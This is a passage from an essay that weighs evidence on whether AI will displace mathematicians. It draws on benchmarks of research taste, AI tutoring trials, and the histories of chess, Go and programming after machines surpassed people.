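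*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark supplies the problem and measures the other two skills. It has eight open-ended tasks from AI research, in areas such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the score. The person or model keeps designing experiments until they have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. Because Opus 4.8 writes everyone's code, programming skill gives no advantage.

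The comparison group was 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on its subject, and the best attempt became the standard. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure efficiency by the chip time needed to reach a given score. If the best expert finishes with a score of 80 after the full 40 hours, and a model first reaches 80 after 20 hours, the model's multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. If the model finishes below the expert, they compare the two at the model's final score. They ran each model six times per task and averaged the results. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models and among the newest, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, against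 $9,123 for an expert.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, measured against the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. So models have recently improved mostly in how quickly they reach a good result. That speed is more valuable to a company short of chips than to a mathematician with a problem that no known approach has solved.

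Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None had a component missing from the existing literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the tasks may not have required new ideas. The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. They then ignored any gain smaller than that variation.

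Machine-learning experiments give much faster feedback than mathematical research. Someone who tries a new mix of training data in TasteVal usually knows within hours whether it helped. A mathematician can work on an approach for a year and still not know whether it almost worked or never could have. Some mathematical work resembles an experiment, such as testing a conjecture on its first million cases. But a higher score in TasteVal is better by definition, while the value of a theorem depends partly on what other people do with it.

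Jaffe and Sherburn also list choosing problems among the parts of taste they didn't measure. Their result therefore supports Borretti on who should direct the work once somebody has set the question, at least for problems with a quick and reliable score.

### Judging theorems and posing problems

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested whether an AI model could recognise the theorems that mathematicians value. Contributors to mathlib list the main results at the top of each file, and Gangloff used these lists as a record of their judgement. The model rated theorems by significance from their statements alone, with the names hidden. When a main result was paired with another theorem from the same branch of mathematics, the model rated the main result higher 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple formula based on features such as the length of the proof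 relative to the statement scored 78%, and the two together scored 81%.

The model was much worse at judging definitions. It rated a file's main definitions above others in only 55% of pairs, while a formula based on how often later work used each definition reached 68%. It was also weak at choosing between versions of the same theorem. When Gangloff mixed real theorems with duller variants written by another AI, the model ranked the real one first in 45% of groups, against 26% for guessing. These choices matter most in designing a library, which Borretti expects AI to do better than people. However, Gangloff suggests that an AI could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use, which would need computing time more than taste.

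Gangloff used two models from 2024 as judges, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so the figures probably understate what current models can do. A bigger limitation is that the test scores models by how well they agree with mathematicians. A model with better judgement than theirs would sometimes disagree with them and lose marks for it, so such a test can show at most that AI has caught up with people.

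One of Gangloff's experiments partly avoids this by testing predictions of which results in a paper would be cited by later papers. Predictions based on the authors' own choices, such as whether they stated a result in the introduction, identified the cited result in 62.5% of pairs. The AI judge identified it in 59%. Combining the judge and the formula with the authors' choices raised the figure to about 65%. The comparison favours the authors, because a result in the introduction is easier to find and cite, but the improvement shows that the AI judge added information that the authors' choices didn't provide.

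*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared how interesting 12 models and 63 people recruited online found school competition problems. The models' ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings, depending on the model, while half of the people accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's ratings. Unlike people, though, the reasoning models treated interest and difficulty as almost the same thing. Although GPT-5, the newest model (August 2025), is better at solving problems than the much smaller and older Mistral 7B, it reproduced the spread of human opinion less well.

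Posing a research problem is harder than rating one. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, had one copy of GPT-5 or GPT-5.3 write problems in differential geometry while another criticised them. They collected 665 problems and judged many of them new and worthwhile, though "not so exciting". They didn't ask experts to rate these alongside mathematicians' problems in a blind test, so the result shows only that AI can produce plausible questions.

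One of the two problems they print also has a flaw that the AI critic should have caught. The question is whether an exotic sphere, which matches an ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly, can be the "soul" of an endless space whose curvature is never negative. The soul is a compact core that captures the shape of the whole space, as a circle does for an endless cylinder. In 1974 Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer found an exotic sphere whose own curvature is never negative. Extending it along a straight line, as one extends a circle into a cylinder, gives a space with that sphere as its soul, so the answer to this version of the question is yes. The problem also includes a version about spaces that twist as they extend, which this one-line argument doesn't cover, but the model presents the two versions as equivalent.

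AI has also chosen from problems that people had already posed. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes a project that gave Gemini 2,649 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and asked it to pick 500 that were interesting and within reach. An AI system then resolved 44 of the 500, or 8.8%. One would need the success rate on the conjectures Gemini passed over to tell whether it chose well.

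AI scores lower at choosing research directions in tests from other fields. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by six models with the papers that human researchers went on to write. The models' ideas matched those papers only 18% as well as human ideas did. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the low match wasn't due to the models finding opportunities people had missed. But those experts were predicting success, and may overlook the same opportunities as their colleagues.

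### Teaching known material

Two trials published in 2025 show how much the design of an AI tutor matters. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard found that physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed GPT-4 tutor as from an active-learning class. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat version did better on the practice problems but scored 17% lower than the control group on a later exam without AI. A version that withheld answers and gave hints written with teachers' help largely avoided this harm.

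A much larger trial has since found a benefit. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 classes in applied subjects, such as statistics and optimisation, between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Instructors designed their own AI tools, from tutors that answer a question with another question to simulated business partners. The researchers randomly chose which classes would get the tools immediately and which would wait a term, then compared the changes in their exam results. The tools raised scores on exams without AI by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be very small. Bastani and Alp Sungu, who had worked on the Turkish experiment, also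 co-wrote this paper.

This trial supports AI as a teaching aid, but it didn't test AI as a replacement for teachers. Every class in both groups had a human instructor, and Li and colleagues attribute the gain partly to what instructors knew about their students. The same limitation applies to *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which reports a similar gain of 0.33 standard deviations for British school pupils who revised science with an AI tutor instead of in the usual way. That estimate is less reliable because about 31% of the pupils dropped out before the final test, more of them from the control group.

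*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Borretti's prediction. In summer 2026 the researchers gave 2,383 people either an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study, or an hour of unrelated videos. Thirteen AI tutors, including GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, taught by text, and expert human tutors taught by video call. People with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or one or two extra correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did 0.58 points better than AI tutors, a difference small enough for the researchers to call the two equivalent.

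Matching human tutors is a weaker result than Borretti's claim that AI will teach better. In three of the four mathematical topics, the best of the 13 AI tutors beat the human average, but picking the best after seeing the results favours whichever one had a lucky group of students. Prices differed much more than results. One AI tutor whose students improved about as much as those with human tutors cost 7 cents a session, while the human rate was $75 an hour. A university that cared only about exam results would already have a reason to replace some human tutoring, even if AI tutors never improved.

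More capable models may not be much better at teaching basic material. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that pools many earlier experiments, found no significant difference between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 in their effects on learning, perhaps because the older model already knew enough for the lessons. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a trial that compared written hints for 274 people learning mathematics, had found the same parity between AI and human help as StudentBench. A lack of practice and motivation may be limiting students in such courses, and even a perfect explanation can't supply those.

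### Explaining new results to experts

None of these trials tests whether AI can explain new mathematics. A GRE tutor can draw on thousands of existing explanations of ratios, but there were no explanations of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof when it came out. The mathematicians Peter Constantin, Mihaela Ignatova and Vlad Vicol wrote the first paper about the construction in that proof within ten days. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* reports that they used Claude and ChatGPT mostly to work out what OpenAI's paper was stating. Over several sessions, they extracted the main properties of the flow. They then checked these properties against the paper, and two colleagues checked them against the Lean code.

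Henry Yuen's frustrating hour with ChatGPT in August had gone worse. Neither case had a comparison group, and the experts in both knew the subject well enough to notice wrong answers. A fair test would give one group of specialists an AI's explanation of a new proof and another group a human expert's explanation, then ask both groups to adapt the proof to a case that neither explanation covered.

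Researchers have measured the writing instead. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) compares AI and human texts about the same 11 research problems. The human papers give significantly more space to explaining methods, stating assumptions and limits, and raising questions for later work. Readers need these parts to continue the research. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores AI proofs on measurable signs of quality, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) also finds that models differ in how clearly they present a proof, whether or not it is correct. Such scores could help companies train models to write better, but they don't measure how much a reader learns.

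### Does a person improve the AI's work?

Borretti answers the direction objection by predicting that an AI with a human director will eventually do worse than the same AI alone. A test of this prediction has to compare the two.

Older research gives him some support. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. To help a stronger AI, a person has to know when to overrule it, and people often got this wrong. But the experiments had ended by mid-2023 and mostly used AI that gave a recommendation for a person to accept or reject, while a mathematician who works with Claude for weeks has many more ways to contribute.

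Newer trials tend not to compare supervised AI tutors with unsupervised ones. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 17 human tutors supervised Google's LearnLM as it taught mathematics to British pupils. The 165 pupils in the trial were better at applying what they had learned to new problems with the supervised AI than with human tutors alone. No group used the AI without a supervisor, so it is unclear whether the supervisors improved the lessons or merely approved them.

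TasteVal has the opposite gap. It tested an AI alone and experts alone, but not experts working with AI. Adding a third group, in which experts could either direct Opus 5.5 or let it work alone, would come very close to testing Borretti's prediction for machine learning. The earlier example of a person who replaces 20 of an AI's 100 picks suggests that an expert with a lower success rate than Opus 5.5 could still help by catching particular errors, such as mistaking a lucky run for an improvement.

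### Whether skill spreads beyond verifiable domains

Borretti concedes that progress may be slower outside verifiable domains. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

Their main evidence is an experiment in which all three took part. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' results as if for a conference, and rejected both with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

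The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to the ones the human authors had taken, but their judgement failed later. They tested ambitious ideas on tiny datasets, treated the failures as findings, and dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. Both agents stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent. A second attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them, but the faults they describe are serious enough that bias probably doesn't explain the rejections.

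Opus 4.8 also took the TasteVal tests, where its multiplier was 0.84, statistically level with the best expert. The model was close to expert level when every experiment returned a score, but well below that level when it had to decide whether the work was good enough. This is strong evidence of a gap in mid-2026, but showing that the gap is growing would take results from at least two generations of models on open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

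Jaffe and Sherburn tested two generations of models on four of their tasks with the score hidden and without telling the model how it would be calculated. Opus 4.5's multiplier fell from 0.14 to 0.057, and the newer Opus 5.0's fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The gap between visible and hidden scoring grew from 0.08 to 0.58 when measured by subtraction, but shrank slightly when measured by division, since Opus 4.5 kept 40% of its multiplier and Opus 5.0 kept 49%. More important for Borretti, the multiplier with the score hidden rose more than ninefold between the two models. This suggests that skill gained elsewhere carried over, although the uncertainty is large with only four tasks, and the tasks were still scored.

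Tests of research judgement without any score give more mixed results. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60% at its highest effort setting, compared with 50% for guessing. In a discussion of the benchmark, *taste can ai models judge ai safety research proposals*, one of its creators doubts that training on one such test would reliably improve results on others, and thinks models would already be much stronger if that were easy. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports a more favourable finding by Anthropic, that Claude Mythos proposed a better next step than the human researcher in 60% of cases, up from 50% for Opus 4.7. But that finding concerns only a single step, and Kirgis and colleagues'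 agents failed at judging a whole project.

Instead of waiting for skill to spread by itself, companies can look for ways to score more kinds of work. Library design could be scored by how often later proofs use a definition. Teaching can be scored by students' exam results, but these are slow to collect. Lean can check many proofs in a minute, whereas StudentBench needed two months for 2,469 tutoring sessions. At that rate, a million sessions would take about 67 years. A company could recruit far more students or train its tutors on simulated ones, but a simulated student is only useful if it gets confused in the same places as a real one.

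## Chess, Go and programming, where AI overtook people earlier

Chess, Go and programming offer evidence of how people behave once AI has overtaken them, which tests of tutors and research agents don't measure. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go player Lee Sedol in 2016, and programmers started handing whole tasks to AI agents in 2025. Borretti compares mathematics with two of these fields. He says it differs from chess because mathematics is useful, and resembles programming, where people can still enjoy the work but lose the community around it.

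### Chess since Deep Blue

Losing to computers hasn't put people off chess. Averre (2026), in *Chess is booming*, reports that Chess.com, one of several large playing sites, had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million. Its users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026. Accounts overstate the number of players, because many people sign up and then stop. The average was no more than about 20 games per account over those three months. The British Championships, which are played in person, had more than 1,700 participants in August, the most in 122 years, according to ChessBase's *Record-breaking British Chess Championships set to begin in Coventry* (2026).

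The best players also earn more than they used to. ChessBase's *The new Prize Money ranking* (2026) says that professionals once barely made a living and that most of the world's top players are now millionaires. World Chess, a company that ranks players by prize money, ranked the Indian grandmaster Praggnanandhaa first for 2026, with $666,229 by 19 November. The world championship match that started on 24 November had a prize fund of $2.5 million.

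Averre attributes the boom to the pandemic, the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* and smartphones, none of which has much to do with chess programs. The boom also came 23 years after Deep Blue's win. So the figures show that people will play a game that machines play far better, but not that the machines made it more popular.

The newcomers don't form the kind of community that chess used to have. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion who is now deputy president of the International Chess Federation, told Averre that many of them have never been to a chess club and hardly any buy books. They play a couple of games a day on their phones. This partly supports Borretti, who expects individual practitioners to outlast their community, though in chess the change came from phones rather than chess engines.

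Anand adds that even casual fans want to know who the best player in the world is, and they evidently mean the best human player. The federation's president, Timur Turlov, wants broadcasts to use AI to show viewers the threats on the board. Borretti doubts that anyone will want explanations of frontier mathematics, but chess viewers want explanations of moves they could never find themselves, because they care about the person who has to find them.

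### What players learned from the machines

Chess and Go also test the study objection, because players now study what the machines found. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared more than 11.6 million moves by elite players between 1985 and 2021 with the choices of strong engines. The top 20 players started to improve in the mid to late 1990s and levelled off in the early 2010s. The best players under 20 improved abruptly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading. The paper found no gain among the best players from the new neural-network engines that arrived in the late 2010s.

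Top players became more accurate as the best engine available to them grew stronger, with a correlation of 0.75. That is weak evidence of cause, since any two things that rise over the same 36 years will correlate. Bilalić and colleagues describe earlier research that offers a better clue. In the 1980s, West German players, who could buy chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who mostly couldn't. The record for the youngest grandmaster also suggests that the machines, or the internet that came with them, helped players improve. Bobby Fischer set the record at 15 years and 6 months in 1958, and it stood until 1991. By 2002 it had fallen to 12 years and 7 months.

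The change in Go was much more sudden. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice. The quality of play hardly changed in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose steeply.

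They also looked for the first move in each game that took it outside every earlier game in the records. After AlphaGo, professionals played this move earlier in the game, even though it should come later each year as the records grow. Before AlphaGo, a novel move scored 0.61 points lower than a familiar one on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which cut the gap to 0.09.

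The players had apparently learned something general about Go, rather than just memorising the program's moves. About 40% of their moves matched its first choice, but when Shin and colleagues removed those, the rest had improved in much the same way. Quality also rose after move 20, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommendations.

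A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but Bilalić and colleagues also describe a natural experiment. Go players doing military service in South Korea had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while players outside the army did.

Lee Sedol said in a lecture that AI had widened the gap between the top Go players and the rest, because the top players use it better (서울신문, *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해*, 2026). He has also said that the difference between himself and today's best player, Shin Jin-seo, is like that between heaven and earth (장, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, 2026).

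People still play far worse than the programs. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that Shin needed a handicap to make his July 2026 games against KataGo competitive. He won with that handicap, and PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* counts this as the first time a person has won a series against such a program.

Go is an unusually favourable case for the study objection, however. A beginner can learn the rules in an hour, plays on the same board as KataGo, and can look at a new KataGo game without having mastered thousands of earlier ones. In mathematics, new results often depend on definitions that depend on other definitions, which is why Borretti expects the frontier to move out of reach. A Go program also gives its student a score for every move, whereas Lean can check that a proof is correct but can't measure how much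 better another approach would have been.

### Why Lee Sedol stopped

Lee retired in November 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo four games to one. He explained, "I'm not at the top, even if I become the number one" (CNN, 2019).

Lee gave 연 (2026) a fuller reason in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*, an August 2026 interview for a South Korean newspaper. He said he had learned Go as an art, which shouldn't have right answers, and that players now study with what amounts to an answer sheet. He had expected to inspire people by advancing the game's technique or showing others a direction. Once he had to understand and follow AI, he couldn't do that, and the work lost its meaning. He laughingly calls himself the first person to lose a job to AI. He has since written books, designed board games and taught at a university, and says he is still looking for his main occupation.

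Lee could have kept competing. Professional Go still pays, and Star News Korea (2026) reports that the winner of this year's LG Cup received 300 million won, roughly $200,000. He stopped because he could no longer discover anything that mattered to other players, and discovery is the part of Go closest to mathematical research. His case fits Borretti's account of motivation better than anything in chess does, but it is one case, and Lee had other reasons to leave. He was 36, past the age when most Go professionals peak, and he had been in a dispute with the Korean players' association for years.

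Go as a whole hasn't had a boom like the one in chess. In 2024 Myongji University in South Korea announced that it would close the Go studies department it had run since the 1990s, partly because fewer people were playing. AI, video games and a shrinking population of children may each have contributed. A game's popularity seems to depend on so many things besides AI that neither the rise of chess nor the difficulties of Go can confidently be attributed to it.

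### How long people could improve an engine

Chess also offers a precedent for the direction objection. In 1998 Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov drew 3–3 in a match in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the use of computers had removed most of his advantage.

People could still add something to a chess engine's play in 2005, when a website held a tournament open to any combination of people and engines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also had engines. They were good at deciding which positions needed more calculation and which engine to rely on when two gave different results. OpenAI's staff guided their Navier–Stokes agents in much the same way.

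Bilalić and colleagues report that by 2006 the best engine a player could buy was rated 2872, a level no person reached until Magnus Carlsen did in 2013. Teams of people and engines kept an edge over engines alone for some years after 2006, and in 2014 one such team finished ahead of them to win a large online tournament. Engines have improved greatly since, and few strong players now think that overruling one is likely to help. The teams' advantage therefore lasted somewhere between 10 and 20 years after Deep Blue, but nobody ran the regular, controlled comparisons that would give a firmer date.

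This is good evidence for Borretti's prediction that human direction will eventually make results worse, and it agrees with the experiments in which people made a stronger AI's results worse by working with it. But the teams lost their advantage partly for a reason specific to chess. Perfect play by both sides almost certainly leads to a draw, and nearly every game in top-level correspondence chess, where the rules allow engines, already ends in one. Once an engine is close to perfect, even an excellent partner can add almost nothing. Mathematics has no such limit, so a person who spots something an AI has missed could still be useful when the AI is far ahead. The lack of a limit also means that an AI's lead over people can grow much larger than it could in chess.

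### Does usefulness explain the difference?

Borretti argues that because mathematics is useful, it won't follow the same course as chess. The Greek geometer Apollonius studied ellipses around 200 BC, and in the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in them. Wigner thought there was something unreasonable about how often existing mathematics turns out to describe nature.

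The example also shows how hard it is to predict which mathematics will be useful, or when. Boaz Barak makes this point in *Math after AI* by citing the number theorist G. H. Hardy, who wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. Number theory now underlies much of the cryptography that protects messages, and satellite navigation needs relativity to give accurate positions.

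It is therefore hard to say how much pure mathematics is funded for its uses. The mathematics division of the US National Science Foundation spent roughly $250 million a year on pure and applied work in the early 2020s, and no accounting category separates grants for mathematics valued for its beauty from grants for mathematics that might later be useful, for example in cryptography. Barak gives a longer history of who has paid for mathematics. Archimedes worked as a military engineer, Pierre de Fermat practised law and Isaac Newton ran the Royal Mint. States began paying for pure research on a large scale only after the royal academies of the seventeenth century. Universities now mostly let mathematicians judge the value of one another's work.

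Suppose a government funds 1,000 projects in pure mathematics at $100,000 each, for a total of $100 million. It can't tell which will matter, but it expects one to lead to something worth $500 million, so it is right to fund them all. If an AI can do the same 1,000 projects at $1,000 each, the government gets the same chance of that result for $1 million. Funding mathematics still makes sense because its applications are unpredictable, but that is no longer a reason to pay mathematicians once AI can do the work.

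Barak replies that replacing human scholars with AI would be unwise even if AI could produce the same value, because applications take so long to appear that nobody could confirm this in the near future. This is a fair argument for a government to keep some mathematicians who explore differently from its AI, as insurance in case the AI isn't exploring the right mathematics. It doesn't justify keeping as many as the government employs now.

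If the pure mathematics that nobody needs had to support itself as chess does, it might have many amateurs, plenty of private tutors and very few professionals who could draw a crowd. Chess has hundreds of millions of online accounts, but its world championship's prize fund is about 1% of what that one American agency spent on mathematics in a year. World Chess counts only 2,189 players in its ranking, and the leaders' incomes are a poor guide to those of the rest, many of whom live by coaching. Averre calls the game commercially underdeveloped for something so popular.

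A bigger difference, which Borretti doesn't mention, is that once an AI proves a conjecture, no person can be the first to prove it, whereas a chess game between two engines leaves the next match between two people as uncertain as before. Tao's warning that AI is using up the stock of good open problems has no equivalent in chess. So even if a theorem has no use, a person who hoped to prove it loses something when an AI does so first. Mowshowitz expects mathematics to survive as a pastime, and chess is good evidence that people will keep solving problems for fun. It is weaker evidence about people who want to add to what is known, and Lee's retirement suggests that some of them will lose interest.

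### Borretti's evidence from programming

When it became clear that AI would take over much of software engineering, Borretti expected to manage AI agents at work and keep the parts he loved for his own time. He would still read technical posts, learn and design programming languages, and write code for small projects. *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* gives reasons why this has been less satisfying than he hoped. People who used to discuss compilers now discuss "loops" and "harnesses", the software that runs an AI model repeatedly and gives it tools. Someone who publishes a handmade project on the code-sharing site GitHub receives careless AI-written pull requests, proposed changes that the owner has to review. Interesting-looking projects turn out to have unreadable AI-written introductions.

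In *No Man Is an Island*, Borretti writes more about losing the audience for his code. If he publishes a way around an obscure technical problem, the next person with that problem will ask Claude, which will solve it without crediting him. If he writes a library (code for others to build on), an AI may use it without its operator ever knowing he exists. If he designs a revolutionary language, people who no longer read code won't care. He can extend his "private garden of code" forever with AI's help, but he has no reason to trade with anyone.

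Evidence from several open-source projects supports the complaint about pull requests. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, estimated in 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports he received were AI slop and that only about 5% of all reports described a real flaw. In January 2026 he stopped paying people for finding flaws. That month the drawing-software company tldraw announced that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. Operating-system projects such as Gentoo and NetBSD had banned AI-generated code in 2024.

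Maintainers have also received some of their best reports from people using AI. In September 2025 Stenberg thanked a researcher whose AI-assisted list of problems led to dozens of fixes in curl. The trouble is that AI lets people send contributions with almost no effort, while reviewing each one takes about as much work as before. If a maintainer needs half an hour per report, reviewing 20 reports to find one real flaw takes ten hours. Those hours would be well spent if ten of the reports described real flaws.

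The best data on a programming community come from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. It received around 200,000 new questions a month at its height and a few thousand by the end of 2025. The decline began before ChatGPT, and many users blamed the site's strict moderators. To isolate the effect of AI, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar Chinese and Russian sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with forums about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

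A programmer who gets an answer from ChatGPT in ten seconds is better off. But the answer stays in a private chat, where nobody else can find or correct it, and nobody earns esteem for giving it. This is very close to what Borretti describes. The study also shows how much has changed since 2023, because it used mathematics as the subject that AI wasn't good at, and nobody could do that now.

### Complaints that are harder to check

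No one has a good measure of whether programmers' conversation has become shallower. Even a count of topics could mislead. If a forum had 1,000 posts a month, 100 of them about compilers, and then gained another 1,000 a month about AI agents, the share about compilers would fall from 10% to 5% even though their number stayed the same. Readers would have to scroll past more posts to find them, but just as many people could still care about compilers.

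Some of Borretti's peers see a new discipline emerging in programming, where he sees decline. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) lists the main findings of a retreat on the future of software development, which are participants' opinions rather than measurements. One is that "harness engineering" is becoming a discipline of its own. Another is that organisations face an apprenticeship crisis, which agrees with Borretti's complaint that programmers have stopped building skill because there is little to learn in writing prompts.

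A post by Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and publishes as antirez, has had more than 536,000 views. He writes that he loves producing software line by line but that AI will change programming forever. The post shows that people still read what programmers write, but it isn't a clear counterexample to Borretti, because it drew that audience with an argument about AI rather than a clever piece of code.

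Nobody reliably counts new programming languages or how many people adopt them, but AI has made them easier to build. In another instalment of *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) describes a group that reproduced a compiler for the old business language COBOL in three days, as 70,000 lines of code in the newer language Rust. Writing a compiler used to be a large part of the work of launching a language. Finding users may have become harder, since AI models write best in languages with plenty of code in their training data. *Things are made by teams* (2026) agrees with cynics that many grand projects built with AI have had little impact. That fits Borretti's picture of the garden, though most new languages and libraries also failed to find an audience before AI.

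Surveys don't show programmers becoming more miserable at work. About a quarter of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey said they were happy in their jobs, up from a fifth the year before. But most of them answered before coding agents had spread very far, and the question was about their jobs. Borretti expected to be content at work, and his disappointment is about what he does in his evenings.

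Some of the unhappiness has other causes. In *joy and curiosity 84*, Ball quotes a passage about GitHub that lists its instability, constant product changes and unclear leadership alongside the noise from its AI assistant. Someone who enjoyed open-source programming less in 2026 than in 2020 might be reacting to any of these.

### Fewer students of computing

Undergraduate enrolment in US computing programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, computing enrolment fell by 18% among undergraduates and 27% among graduate students. So the undergraduate decline sped up, from about 7% in the first year.

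AI is a plausible cause, because students can see that agents now do much of what junior programmers were hired for. But technology companies had already cut hiring in 2022, when interest rates rose and the pandemic boom ended, and students often react late to changes in the job market. After the dot-com crash, the number of new computer science students at US research universities fell by about half between 2000 and 2007, and later recovered. Many graduate students in American computing programmes come from abroad, so stricter visa rules probably account for some of the larger fall there.

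Whatever the causes, the figures are relevant to Borretti's claim that few people keep up an activity for its own sake. Students who leave when the jobs get worse were presumably there at least partly for the jobs. A department that loses 18% of its students can carry on with fewer lecturers. Mathematics departments may be more vulnerable, since much of their teaching is for students of engineering, economics and computing, who take calculus because their degrees require it.

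### Where mathematics fits

School competitions and recreational problem-solving are most like chess. Organisers can keep computers out of the room, and spectators care who wins because the contestants are people. Mathematics that a company commissions is more like programming, because the customer wants the result and can switch to AI as quickly as software firms did.

Pure research partly resembles both. It faces little commercial pressure, and the universities that pay for it change slowly. A proof from 1850 is still worth learning, while a code library from 2015 may no longer run, so a mathematician who stops discovering things has much more left to study and teach than a programmer does. But researchers earn esteem by adding something new, as library authors do and as Lee hoped to, and AI competes with them directly in doing so.

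Mathematicians also have far fewer peers than chess players do. Chess could lose nine-tenths of its players and still fill its tournaments. A narrow speciality in mathematics may have only a few dozen active researchers worldwide, and if ten of them stop, the others may have nobody left to read their papers.

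## What mathematicians say people will still be needed for

Most of the mathematicians who think people will still be needed weren't replying to Borretti. Some published before he did, and most of the others were reacting to announcements by OpenAI and its rivals. But they defend many of the roles on his list, so his answers are relevant to their arguments too.

Few mathematicians argue that people will still be needed because they will remain better than AI at proofs. *Mathematics in the age of AI*, which grew out of a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, takes as a hypothesis that AI will do research-level mathematics and asks what the goals of that research are.

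### Understanding as the product

The most common answer is human understanding, and people who give it often quote William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, and that theorems are only a means to this.

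Thurston drew part of his evidence from his own career. In the 1970s he proved a string of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of good questions remained, but he had given his colleagues finished results and little of the thinking behind them. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his methods, and a large community took them up.

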